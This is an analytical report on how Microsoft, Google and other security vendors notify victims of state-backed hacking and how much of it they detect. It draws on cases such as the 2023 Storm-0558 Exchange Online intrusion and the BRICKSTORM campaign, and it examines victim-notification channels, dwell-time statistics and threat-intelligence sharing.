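Microsoft and Google have both published totals, but the totals count different things. In July 2019 Microsoft said it had told nearly 10,000 customers in the past year that a state had targeted or compromised them. About 84% of the attacks were on business customers and the rest were on personal email accounts. In October 2021 Microsoft said it had sent more than 20,500 notifications over three years. If the two figures are comparable, nearly half of those notifications came in the first year, and the other two years averaged about 5,000 each. Either Microsoft sent fewer warnings after the first year, or it changed how it counted them.

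Huntley (2019), in *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*, reported that Google sent more than 12,000 warnings to users in 149 countries between July and September 2019, within 10% of the number for the same months of 2018. Gidwani (2020), in *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing*, reported almost 40,000 warnings for the whole of 2019, nearly a quarter fewer than in 2018, which implies a 2018 total of about 53,000. Almost all of the fall must therefore have come outside July to September. Gidwani gives Google's improved protections as one reason for the fall. They may have helped, but such an uneven fall could also mean that 2018 had one or two unusually large campaigns.

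A single campaign can move these numbers. Google had sent more than 50,000 warnings in 2021 by mid-October, about a third more than at the same point in 2020, and it attributed the rise largely to one campaign it had blocked by the Russian group APT28. At Microsoft, the number of affected customers in Ukraine rose from six to more than 1,200 in a year, mainly because of Nobelium, a Russian group that Microsoft now calls Midnight Blizzard. A rise in warnings can therefore mean more attacks, better detection or one attacker emailing many targets.

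Most warnings concern failed attacks. Microsoft calculated from its notifications that Russian groups succeeded 21% of the time in the year to June 2020 and 32% in the following year. The rate depends heavily on how many crude, high-volume campaigns are counted, because they add many failures. In June 2021, for example, Microsoft's *New Nobelium activity* described only three known break-ins from attempts on organisations in 36 countries. Microsoft notified the three victims through the same process as all the customers that had kept the attackers out.

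It is difficult to extend either series beyond 2021. Microsoft (2025) used its notification data to show which sectors state-backed groups targeted most: IT companies (26%), research and academia (14%) and government (12%). But its country figures count "events", with 623 in the United States, 603 in Israel and 277 in Ukraine. Microsoft (2026) covers the year to June 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israel is world's second-most targeted country by cyberattacks, Microsoft finds* quotes 531 events in the United States and 210 in Israel. The key figures on Microsoft's web page introducing the 2026 edition do not include a count of notifications.

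The newspaper does not explain what Microsoft counted as an event, or whether the newer list covers only attacks by states, as the older one did. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that attacks on Israel fell by two-thirds.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 to July 2019 | 781 | Attacks that Microsoft reported through AccountGuard | Infosecurity Magazine |
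| Year to July 2019 | Nearly 10,000 | Customers that Microsoft notified | Vumetric |
| July to September 2019 | More than 12,000 | Google warnings | Huntley |
| 2019 | Almost 40,000 | Google warnings | Gidwani |
| Three years to 2021 | More than 20,500 | Microsoft notifications | Microsoft |
| January to mid-October 2021 | More than 50,000 | Google warnings | Google |
| Year to June 2025 | 623 | Events in the United States | Microsoft |
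| Year to June 2026 | 531 | Events in the United States | The Jerusalem Post |

Even the older totals can't be used to work out how many people the companies warned. Gidwani found that attackers had targeted one in five of the warned accounts more than once, so some people may have received several warnings. The same problem affects Infosecurity Magazine's AccountGuard figure of about 742 American organisations, which it calculated as 95% of 781. The 781 were attacks, and one party or think tank could have been attacked several times.

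### When a real warning looks like phishing

Attackers often imitate security warnings because people tend to act on them quickly. *Week 20* (2022), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a forged Microsoft email about a suspicious sign-in from Moscow. In 2023 Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, posing as technical support staff in Teams chats. The group sent messages from domains with names like "azuresecuritycenter" and asked people to type a code into the sign-in app on their phones. Entering the code let the attackers into the account. The campaign affected fewer than 40 organisations. Microsoft notified them directly, but by then some of their staff had just been tricked by a false security message.

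In June 2024 Microsoft contacted customers about Midnight Blizzard again, this time because the group had broken into Microsoft's corporate email and read messages between the company and its customers. Microsoft wanted to show each customer what the group had taken. Its notification emails reported data theft from Microsoft, not a state attack on the customer's systems, but they had to reach the same sort of recipient, who had to trust them just as much.

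Paganini (2024), in *Russia-linked Midnight Blizzard stole email of more Microsoft customers*, reproduced the text of Microsoft's notification email. The subject line began "Action Required", and Microsoft explained in the email that it had built a secure system for viewing the stolen emails. To use it, the recipient had to follow a link and fill in a form with the organisation's tenant ID, an access code from the bottom of the email, and the addresses of people who could nominate reviewers. The link led to a site built with Power Apps, a Microsoft tool for making simple apps and web pages, and many recipients did not recognise the address as Microsoft's.

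Microsoft asked for the names of people with authority because it had to limit who could read the stolen mail. But its message also had an urgent subject line and an unfamiliar link, and security training teaches people to distrust that combination.

Information Age's *Microsoft fumbles data breach notification* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, as saying that the emails also failed two technical checks. One check, SPF, compares the sending server with a list of approved servers that the domain's owner publishes. The other, DKIM, looks for a valid digital signature. Spam filters rely on both, and an SPF check had sent the forged email in the Swiss case to the spam folder. A filter that applied the same rule to Microsoft's genuine notice could have hidden it too.

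Microsoft emailed the notices to the tenants' administrators, but BornCity's *Midnight Blizzard hack* points out that administrator accounts ideally have no mailbox. Many organisations reserve these accounts for emergencies, which makes them harder to attack. Beaumont said that Microsoft had broken its own process for data breaches by not putting the notices in its customer portal or telling customers through their account managers. He urged organisations to search all their email back to the beginning of June.

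Thanos Vrachnos, a security consultant, told reporters that several of his clients had received Microsoft's warning email and all of them feared it was phishing. Some asked about it in online forums or contacted their account managers, who eventually confirmed it was real. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed for sending out hack email warnings* reported that people had submitted the email's link more than a hundred times to a service that checks for malicious websites.

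That number shows that the suspicion was common, but it is a poor measure of how many customers missed the message. Some submissions may have come from automatic filters or the same person trying twice, and anyone who checked the link had at least seen the email. People who asked Microsoft through another route did what a careful recipient should do. It would be a more serious failure if the email went to spam or an unused mailbox, and nobody has published a count of those cases.

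### The Review Board's "amber alert"

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents, had described much the same problem about three months before the emails went out. In its March 2024 report on the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, the Board found that a significant number of the victims Microsoft notified had either not seen the message or suspected it was malicious.

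Some victims were government employees whose personal accounts the attackers had broken into. Federal agencies could have approached them in person, but legal and contractual barriers slowed Microsoft's sharing of the victims' details, and the agencies could help only after a court had issued a warrant. More than a month passed after Microsoft's first notifications before agencies had spoken to their own staff and law enforcement field offices had reached other victims.

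The Board recommended that cloud companies, phone makers and the government develop an "amber alert" for serious cases. In the United States, an Amber Alert notifies people of an abducted child through their phones, usually with a loud tone. The Board wanted a warning that victims would recognise at once and not mistake for a phishing email. It also called for a process to identify and support people whom attackers target for national security reasons, and asked the government to remove barriers to working with victims.

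The existing alert system can't warn just the person whose account was compromised, because it broadcasts to every phone in an area and has no record of who owns them. Knake proposes a separate system, in which the hardest step is matching an account at one company with a phone that another company has on record. A cloud provider may have only the victim's email address, and neither company should hand over its customer list.

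He proposes that both companies convert their records into hashes, which are codes computed from the original text, and send the codes to a sealed system. The same email address always produces the same code, so the system can find the match and the phone company can deliver the alert. Hashing alone would not protect the lists, since anyone can compute the codes for a million likely addresses and compare them with those in the lists. Both companies would therefore have to trust the sealed system. The matching would also have to be almost perfectly accurate, because sending an alert to the wrong person would itself be a privacy breach.

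Knake estimates that the founders would need to commit at least $10 million, and thinks companies are unlikely to build the system just for the few victims the Board had in mind. He suggests widening it to cover any compromised account. He also found no data showing that people would trust an alert on their phone more than other messages. FEMA, which runs the American alert system, has a web page rebutting rumours about the system, including one that the sound of an alert activates vaccines.

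*A Roadmap for Improving Cyber Victim Notification* (Knake, August 2025) concluded that the problems the Board had identified were still unsolved. It calls the Exchange review the Board's final report, and the Board is no longer there to press for solutions. Microsoft welcomed the review and said it had introduced measures to prevent a similar incident, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, but preventing incidents is separate from notifying victims when they occur.

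### Cheaper ways to be believed

For the small number of people at high risk, Knake thinks better use of existing channels would probably be enough. His main example is Apple, which warns people when it finds evidence that someone has attacked their iPhones with commercial spyware of the kind governments buy. It sends an email and a text message and shows the warning on the customer's account page. Recipients can confirm that the warning is real by ignoring any links and going to Apple's site themselves to look for it. In April 2024 Apple sent such warnings to people in 92 countries.

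Apple also refers recipients to outside help, including Access Now, a non-profit organisation with a security helpline for activists, journalists and human rights groups. The helpline received 4,337 requests in 2024, though not all came from people Apple had warned. Apple gave Access Now $525,000 between January and September of that year, including $250,000 for the helpline. Access Now does not help people affiliated with current holders of political office, so some obvious targets would have to find help elsewhere. One such target is Shashi Tharoor, an Indian member of parliament, who announced in October 2023 that he had received a warning from Apple and had verified that it was genuine.

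A more forceful method is to require a password reset even if the attacker doesn't have the password. When email stops working, the user goes to the sign-in page and sees the warning. Knake argues that any accompanying text message or phone call will be more believable, because the sender evidently knows that the account has stopped working. That may be true in most cases, but attackers can lock people out of their accounts too, as Storm-0940's password guessing showed. An attacker who did that deliberately could then text the user about the locked account and seem just as well informed.

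Knake also wants vendors to tell victims more. Cloud providers often know which group was responsible and what it accessed, but they typically don't tell individual users. He believes companies exaggerate the risk of revealing their methods, and points out that the US government came to a similar view about its own warnings. Extra detail would not be enough for many people, who lack the skills to act on it and need someone to help them secure the account.

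Google recommends one fairly simple step, joining its Advanced Protection Program. Members sign in with a physical security key or, since 2024, a passkey, which is a digital key kept on a phone or computer. Gidwani wrote in 2020 that Google had yet to see anyone in the programme successfully phished, even among those whom attackers targeted repeatedly. Members may be more careful than other users, but the key also helps because a stolen password is not enough to sign in without it. A warning that persuades someone to join could therefore help protect them from later phishing, even if Google had already blocked the attack that prompted the warning.

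### What experiments can tell vendors

The best evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from notifications about security flaws, not state attacks. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) describes the usual design, in which researchers find a flaw that affects many websites, notify the owners and later rescan the sites to see who has fixed it. If they delay notifying some owners, they can compare the two groups. The results have been inconclusive on many points, although a literature review in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) found that notified owners usually fix more problems than owners in a control group.

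Researchers in these studies often had trouble delivering their warnings. In some studies, more than half of the emails bounced because public records of website owners were wrong or standard addresses such as "webmaster" did not exist. To get around this, Stock and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they looked up contact details by hand and tried post, telephone and social media as well as email.

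*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a larger randomised trial of this idea, with 1,359 German website operators whose sites were accidentally exposing information. The researchers collected addresses by hand, and fewer than 2% of their messages came back as undeliverable. Some operators received an email and others a letter, and some of the messages described in more detail how someone could exploit the leak. Within a month, 48.9% of the notified operators had fixed the problem, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

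Letters did better than emails by up to 25 percentage points. Longer descriptions of the danger did not help in emails and made some letters less effective. This is surprising because several earlier studies found that fuller messages led to more repairs. Perhaps instructions for fixing a problem help, while a vivid account of what might go wrong makes a message from a stranger look more like a scam.

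These percentages don't apply directly to state attacks. The German operators had one known leak to close, whereas the victim of a spy has to find out what the intruder touched and whether the intruder is still inside. A vendor can also be better known than a university researcher. In a survey that Knake cites, 65% of Americans said they trusted Google and 58% Microsoft. That trust helps only if recipients believe the company sent the message, which they doubted in June 2024.

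The finding about letters is probably relevant to slower attacks. Espionage intrusions often go undetected for months, so a letter that took three days to arrive could still be valuable, and an intruder reading the target's email wouldn't see it. Against an intruder as fast as Storm-0940, a letter would arrive too late to help.

Vendors could run better experiments than outside researchers can. A vendor could warn every target and randomly vary the wording or channel, since leaving some targets of a state attack unwarned as a control group would be hard to justify. Google and Microsoft can see from their own records whether a recipient then changes a password, turns on two-step verification or signs in to read the full alert. The share of recipients who take one of these steps within a day would be more useful to publish than the number of warnings sent.

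## How much do vendors catch, and what do they miss?

Nobody knows what share of state-backed intrusions security vendors catch, because nobody can count the intrusions that remain hidden. The closest available measure is Mandiant's yearly breakdown of how its clients first learned of intrusions. In 2025, 52% detected the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. Another 34% heard about it from an outside entity, down from 43%, and 14% heard from the attacker.

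"Outside entity" could mean the police, a government agency, a business partner or a security vendor. Mandiant counts notifications from attackers separately, but its headline figures do not separate vendors from the rest. Even a separate figure would not show the vendors' full contribution, because if a vendor's EDR software raises an alarm and the customer's staff investigate it, the case presumably counts as an internal detection. Vendors may therefore have contributed to far more than 34% of the discoveries, while their direct warnings may account for only a small part of that 34%.

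The figures also mix spies with criminals. Ransomware made up 13% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and outside entities gave the first warning in only 15% of those cases. If both splits cover all of Mandiant's cases, the share for everything except ransomware is

(34 − 0.13 × 15) / 0.87 ≈ 37%

That is only slightly higher, and the remaining cases still include many thieves and fraudsters. Espionage groups made up 16% of the threat clusters Mandiant saw in 2025, double their 2024 share, but the headline figures do not show who discovered their intrusions.

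### What dwell time can and can't show

The median dwell time Mandiant reports has fallen greatly in ten years, although it has risen slightly since 2023. The 2015 figure comes from SecurityWeek, the 2024 breakdown from Google Cloud, and the 2025 breakdown from Help Net Security.

| Year | All cases (median days) | Found internally | Reported by an outside entity | Reported by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
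| 2015 | 146 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 16 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 5 |
| 2025 | 14 | About 9 | 25 | – |

The 25-day figure for outside warnings is almost unchanged from Google Cloud's 2024 figure of 26 days. Help Net Security compares it with 11 days in 2024, which would be a sharp deterioration. The 11-day figure may combine warnings from outside entities with the much quicker ones from attackers.

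Outside warnings come later than internal discoveries, but this doesn't mean vendors are slower than customers. An outsider usually gives the first warning only when the customer has missed the intruder, so these cases are likely to be harder from the start.

Some of the long decline in the median also reflects more ransomware cases rather than better detection. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 2024 they did so after a median of five days. More such cases lower the overall median even if defenders get no better at finding spies. The median for espionage in 2025 was still 122 days, not far below the 146 days for all cases in 2015.

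Median dwell time can rise because detection has improved. Suppose investigators find nine intrusions in a year, with dwell times of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 days, for a median of 10. They then use a new search method and find four more intruders, each of whom had been inside for over a year. The median rises to 14 days, even though the investigators caught more intruders. Mandiant attributes the rise in its own median from 11 to 14 days mainly to long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers, and some of those cases may have surfaced because people had learned what to look for.

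All these figures come from one incident responder, Mandiant, whose clients have a problem serious enough to need outside investigators and the money to hire them. The sample excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered. It also misses many that ended quickly, because a customer who gets an early warning from Microsoft and shuts the attacker out by resetting a password has no reason to call Mandiant. The figures therefore leave out some of the vendors' best work as well as their worst failures, and they can't show which omission is larger.

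### When two vendors follow the same attackers

Another approach is to compare what two vendors know about the same groups. If both see nearly everything a group does, their lists of its addresses, domains and malicious files should largely match. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for two leading sellers of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers that customers can use to defend themselves.

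Such comparisons are rare because the subscriptions cost $100,000 or more a year and the contracts forbid customers from sharing the data with researchers. One member of the team got access by working as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both vendors. The intern analysed the data on the premises and gave the others only aggregate results, and the team agreed not to name the vendors. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained about 420,000 indicators of compromise attached to 7,308 reports.

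The vendors used different names for the same attackers, so the researchers translated them with a list kept by Florian Roth, a well-known security researcher. This gave them 22 groups that both vendors said they tracked. They then checked how many of the indicators for each group appeared in both sets:

| Type of indicator | Average share listed by both vendors |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses | 2.8% |
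| Domains | 4.0% |
| File fingerprints | 2.5% |

The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for its internet addresses. The researchers had made choices that should have raised the overlap, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days rather than the 30 used in an earlier study.

In a comparison of the two vendors' wider feeds over five months of 2018, only 44 indicators appeared in both, 13% of the smaller feed and 1.3% of the larger. Most of these shared indicators reached the second vendor late, and the average delay was more than a month. That is too late to block a fast attack, though a customer could still use the indicator to search old records for a spy.

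Low overlap suggests that each vendor saw only a fraction of what the groups were doing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a similar comparison between two catches. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 of a group's domains, and 4% of the combined list appears in both, which means that they share about 77. If each vendor had found its domains at random, the second vendor's success in finding 77 of the first vendor's 1,000 would suggest that it finds about 7.7% of everything. The group would then have about 13,000 domains:

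1,000 × 1,000 / 77 ≈ 13,000

Together the two vendors would have found about 15% of the domains. But vendors don't find domains at random. If one has most of its customers in Europe and the other in Asia, their findings would overlap very little even if each covered its own region well, and the calculation would underestimate the share of domains each one finds.

The study's figures could understate what vendors know for other reasons too. Two vendors may define a group differently, so one name in Roth's list covers two slightly different sets of intruders. The study also covered only the indicators the vendors published with their reports. The researchers excluded one vendor's separate bulk feed because the other vendor had no equivalent. A vendor can also use an indicator in its own products without publishing it.

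The number of indicators a vendor knows also doesn't show how many victims it would detect. A vendor that knows only one of the twenty addresses a group used against a customer could still catch the group, and a vendor that knows nineteen could miss the break-in that used the twentieth. The study therefore gives customers good reason not to rely on one vendor's list, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins the vendors missed.

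Customers don't seem to press vendors about missed attacks. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. The interviewees valued small, carefully chosen feeds that saved their analysts' time. When they called a feed accurate, they meant it produced few false alarms, and they did not mention the attacks it might miss.

The vendors have changed a great deal since 2018, so the percentages may no longer hold. *Helping hands*, a later study by Bouwman and Le Pochat, examined malicious domains listed by a large threat-sharing community. Existing abuse-detection services already knew 58.4% of all the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The study did not compare vendors or focus on state attackers, but it suggests that coverage can drop when attackers take up a new theme.

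### BRICKSTORM and the machines without sensors

Some attackers leave almost no indicators for two vendors to share. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025 at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. The intruders planted a back door called BRICKSTORM on network appliances without EDR. It lets them return to a machine and route their traffic through it. Mandiant attributes the activity to a cluster it calls UNC5221 and other closely related clusters, and suspects a link to China.

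The intruders moved from an appliance to vCenter, the software an organisation uses to manage its virtual servers. They signed in with valid passwords, probably captured on the appliance. In at least two cases they then cloned important servers to extract the passwords or other secrets stored on them, which avoids EDR as described earlier. One log shows that a clone of a domain controller, the server that holds an organisation's user accounts, existed for less than half an hour.

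In another log, an intruder created an administrator account on vCenter, used it to install BRICKSTORM and then deleted the account, all in under thirteen minutes. In several cases, intruders signed in to a company's internal code repository with an employee's credentials and downloaded the code as ZIP files, as the employee might have done.

vCenter's logs had recorded both the clone and the short-lived account, but security teams often do not collect such logs or monitor appliances. EDR vendors were watching the laptops and ordinary servers, but the intruders did much of their work on machines that sent those vendors no data.

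The intruders' average stay of 393 days is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. An organisation that kept 90 days of logs and discovered an intruder on day 393 would have records of less than a quarter of the intrusion and none of the break-in. Yoder and colleagues report that in many cases they could not establish how the intruders first got in, although in at least one case the intruders had used a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer had not yet fixed.

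Mandiant found no case of the intruders reusing a domain or an identical malicious file, so it couldn't connect the victims by searching for one victim's indicators at the others. Yoder and colleagues don't explain step by step how they made the connection, but the rules they published for finding more victims show what the intrusions had in common.

The intruders had altered the BRICKSTORM file for each victim without rewriting the whole program. One of Mandiant's detection rules lists about fifty short pieces of text, mostly the program's function names, and flags any file that contains at least eight. To escape this rule, an intruder would have to remove or disguise most of them. Some BRICKSTORM files had disguised code, so Mandiant wrote other rules that match sequences of machine instructions and skip the parts that vary.

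Analysts found more clues in the intruders' behaviour. The intruders repeatedly targeted vCenter, cloned servers that held passwords and soon deleted the clones. They did this mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The hours are weak evidence by themselves, since Singapore and Perth are in the same time zone, but they add to the evidence from the unusual sequence of actions. The clustering methods described earlier use the same principle, but here the analysts had to rely on features the intruders found harder to change.

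A rule can also find malware only if there is data to search. Some customers ran Mandiant's rules on backups that included copies of their appliances' disks, and found BRICKSTORM there. In several cases, an old backup still contained the file after the intruders had deleted it from the live machines. Backups can therefore make up for a missing sensor, but only after the event and only if the customer has kept them.

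In The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said he expected many organisations that searched to find that the group had been in their networks for some time. If he was right, the 393-day average left out victims who had not yet discovered the intrusion. The intruders were also prepared for discovery. At one victim, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it inactive until a date months later.

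### The forged keys to Exchange Online

Microsoft had plenty of sensors in place during the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion because the attackers were using its own email service, but it still learned of the intrusion from a customer. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the email service accepts as proof of who the person is. The system signs each token with a secret key so that the email service can check it is genuine. A group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group could use the key to make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

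The key should have worked only for personal accounts. But a flaw in Microsoft's checks let its business email service accept the forged tokens too, which gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a large outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

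| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May | The attackers first enter a mailbox, as far as Microsoft's logs show |
| 15 June | Security staff at the US State Department notice unusual access to email |
| 16 June | A rule that State wrote itself raises several alerts, and State contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State confirms the intrusion, and Microsoft notifies a British victim |
| 23 June | Microsoft notifies the US Commerce Department |
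| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the attackers are using the key to forge tokens |
| 11 July | Microsoft announces the intrusion publicly |

The Board's June dates are hard to reconcile. It says Microsoft revoked the key as stolen on 24 June but learned that someone was misusing it on 26 June, and it does not explain the order. The start date of 15 May is also uncertain. Microsoft worked it out from logs that it normally kept for 30 days, so the attackers may have been reading email earlier.

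The State Department found the attackers through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the messages in a mailbox. Its staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to alert them to any others. They investigated the alert even though the rule had produced false alarms before and the activity could have been innocent.

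The log was available only with a more expensive licence, which State had bought and few if any of the other victims had. The Board stresses that buying the licence would not have been enough. The log was huge, few organisations studied it closely, and State's rules drew on three years' experience of investigating strange access to mailboxes.

Microsoft missed the attack because its systems checked whether a token had a valid signature but not whether Microsoft had issued it. Google records credentials when it issues them, where possible, and can look them up later. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the attack by itself if it had set up alerts for tokens that differed from those its own system produced. Microsoft was already collecting telemetry on the attackers' sign-ins, so its main problem was that it had no test to pick out the forged tokens.

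Once State had raised the alarm, Microsoft could use its view across customers to find the other victims, most of whom nobody else could have identified. No legitimate system was using the revoked key, so any token signed with it had to come from the attackers, and Microsoft could search its records for such tokens. It counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

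So one customer had to notice something abnormal before the vendor could find out how far the attack had spread. A vendor that fails to notice an attack may still be the only organisation able to list the victims. Vendors can also notice attacks that a single customer would miss. In the ConnectWise campaign, Huntress and Microsoft could compare sign-ins that meant little to any one customer.

### The argument over paid logs

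The other victims had trouble investigating because they had not bought the same licence. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them after the attack, but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. It initially told the Commerce Department that the attackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. British investigators, who also lacked the logs, spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft had initially suggested that the attackers were stealing tokens from those devices.

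The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer with that log therefore had at least a chance of catching them. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, called charging extra for such records "a recipe for inadequate visibility", according to Help Net Security's *Thanks Storm-0558! Microsoft to expand default access to cloud logs*.

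Microsoft changed the policy within weeks. It announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers with standard licences would get more types of log and that it would keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. It later credited the decision to its work with CISA and customers. The rollout began in September 2023 and took months. Microsoft made 11 of the 30 new logs generally available that November, and the other 19, including those for Exchange, went through a public preview first. In February 2024 CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, regardless of licence.

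The Board also recommended that every cloud company record all access to customers' business data, including access by the company's own staff, and keep those records for at least six months at no extra charge. It accepted that many customers would still need help analysing them.

Even the new policy would not have kept logs long enough for customers to rule out earlier attacks by Storm-0558. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the group might have taken the key in 2021. Wes Miller of the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2023) observed that customers would need logs going back to April 2021 to check. A customer with the cheaper business licence could then look back only to June 2023, and one with the more expensive licence to September 2022, unless it had been saving the logs elsewhere. A 180-day log would also cover less than half of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

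### Where the gaps are

To catch an intruder, a vendor needs a record of the intruder's activity and a way to distinguish that activity from ordinary work. The record must reach the vendor and still exist when someone searches it, and the vendor must control its own systems. Attackers have found ways to prevent each of these conditions from being met.

The most basic gap is systems without a sensor, because the vendor has no data from them to analyse. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who stay on VPN appliances and routers and use the devices' built-in ability to copy network traffic. They can collect passwords and other sensitive data this way without touching a laptop or server. The devices also have little storage, so investigators who arrive later may find few traces.

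Sensors on neighbouring machines can help detect an intruder on an appliance. An appliance rarely has a reason to sign in to a Windows server, so EDR on the server may record the intruder moving there. Firewall records can also show an appliance contacting an address that does not belong to its manufacturer. The first method fails if the intruder never moves to another machine. The second works only if somebody knows which appliances the organisation has, and Yoder and colleagues found that organisations often keep poor inventories of them.

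Vendors can also miss activity when they don't receive an organisation's data. The organisation may use a rival's product, keep its appliance logs to itself or, like the Commerce Department, lack the licence needed to create the record. This affects other customers too, because the vendor has fewer records to compare with theirs.

Cross-customer comparison works much better against a broad campaign than against an attacker with few targets. Suppose a vendor has the records of one in ten possible targets, and an attacker picks victims at random. If the attacker breaks into 20 organisations, there is a 39% chance that the vendor has records from fewer than two of them and so cannot compare victims. If the attacker breaks into only five, the chance is 92%. Real attackers do not choose at random, and a vendor that specialises in the industry they target most will do better than this.

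Even when the records reach the vendor, an intruder can hide by using valid accounts and tools already installed on the victim's systems. North Korean IT workers sign in to accounts their employers gave them. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage. Storm-0558 went further and forged tokens that the email service accepted as real. A rule like State's can catch such intruders by flagging unusual behaviour, but someone has to learn what is normal for that organisation and tolerate the false alarms.

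A vendor comparing activity across customers also has no exact match to search for when an intruder uses a new domain and a new file for each victim. The BRICKSTORM group also signed in to email accounts through commercial VPN services and hijacked home routers, whose addresses changed too quickly for a shared list to be much use. Vendors may also not yet know what an attack on a new flaw looks like. Kutscher reports that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available.

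Such discipline takes a lot of resources, and attackers can't always keep it up. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had used more sophisticated hidden networks in the past. The company believed that an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler servers, which were easier to identify once the State Department had reported the intrusion.

Expired logs are probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because keeping logs longer costs money but needs no new detection method. Old logs matter most when a vendor has just learned to recognise an attacker and wants to know whom they attacked last year. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep records of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires, and perhaps ten years for some types of log. Longer storage does not help if the intruder deletes the records first. Mandiant advises organisations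 to send logs immediately to a separate central store and to set an alert if a system unexpectedly stops sending them.

A compromise of the vendor itself is the hardest gap for customers to deal with. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It had considered 46 explanations, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. It lacked the logs to show how or when the theft had happened.

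Microsoft mainly suspected that Storm-0558 found the key during a 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, but it had no direct evidence of this. The attackers had apparently compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its network without detecting the problem, and the attackers used that access to get in. Customers could not have seen any of this in their own records. They could first have noticed the attack when Storm-0558 used the key to open mailboxes. State caught it then because its own staff were checking Microsoft's records instead of relying on Microsoft to do it.

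## How far do vendors serve as the industry's sharing hubs?

The State Department's alert to Microsoft in June 2023 also helped victims the department had never contacted. Organisations often learn of attacks on others through a shared supplier.

Companies can also warn each other without a vendor. In many industries they belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an association through which banks, hospitals or power companies exchange what they know about attacks.

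### Forty-five links or ten

If ten firms want to exchange warnings directly, every pair of them needs a link:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

Ten firms need 45 links if each shares directly with all the others, but only ten if they all share through a hub. For 1,000 firms, the figures are 499,500 and 1,000. The difference matters because each link requires somebody to answer at both ends, a confidentiality agreement between the two firms, and a format both can read.

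But an ISAC is a hub too, and its ten members also need only ten links. A vendor's customers have much less to do before a warning can go out, because the vendor already has the records. An ISAC member has to notice the attack, decide to tell the others and write up the finding in a form they can use.

Suppose an ISAC member manages each of those three steps half the time. The other members then receive a useful report of one in eight attacks on that member. If an attacker breaks into three of the ten firms, the chance that at least one of them sends a useful report is 33%. Suppose instead that all ten firms use the same vendor, which has a 50% chance of spotting the attack in any one victim's records. The chance that it spots the attack in the records of at least one of the three is 88%.

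These numbers are invented, and the second calculation overstates the vendor's chance of detecting the attack because it treats the three victims as independent chances. The vendor examines all of them with the same software and rules, so if it misses an attack once, it will probably miss it again. In the worst case, its chance of detecting the attack stays at 50%. Ten ISAC members with different products and staff are less likely to miss the same attacks.

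Once a vendor recognises an attack, it can write a detection rule, test it on stored records to see how many false alarms it raises, and send it to every customer. The recipients learn that a certain file or sequence of commands is malicious, but not whose network it came from. A victim worried about lawsuits or headlines might tell an ISAC nothing, but it has usually agreed to this reuse in its contract with the vendor.

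Sending an update to every customer at once is also risky. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one to help its software detect a new attack technique. A fault in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. A bad indicator in an ISAC's email does less damage because each member decides whether to use it.

### What customers agree to

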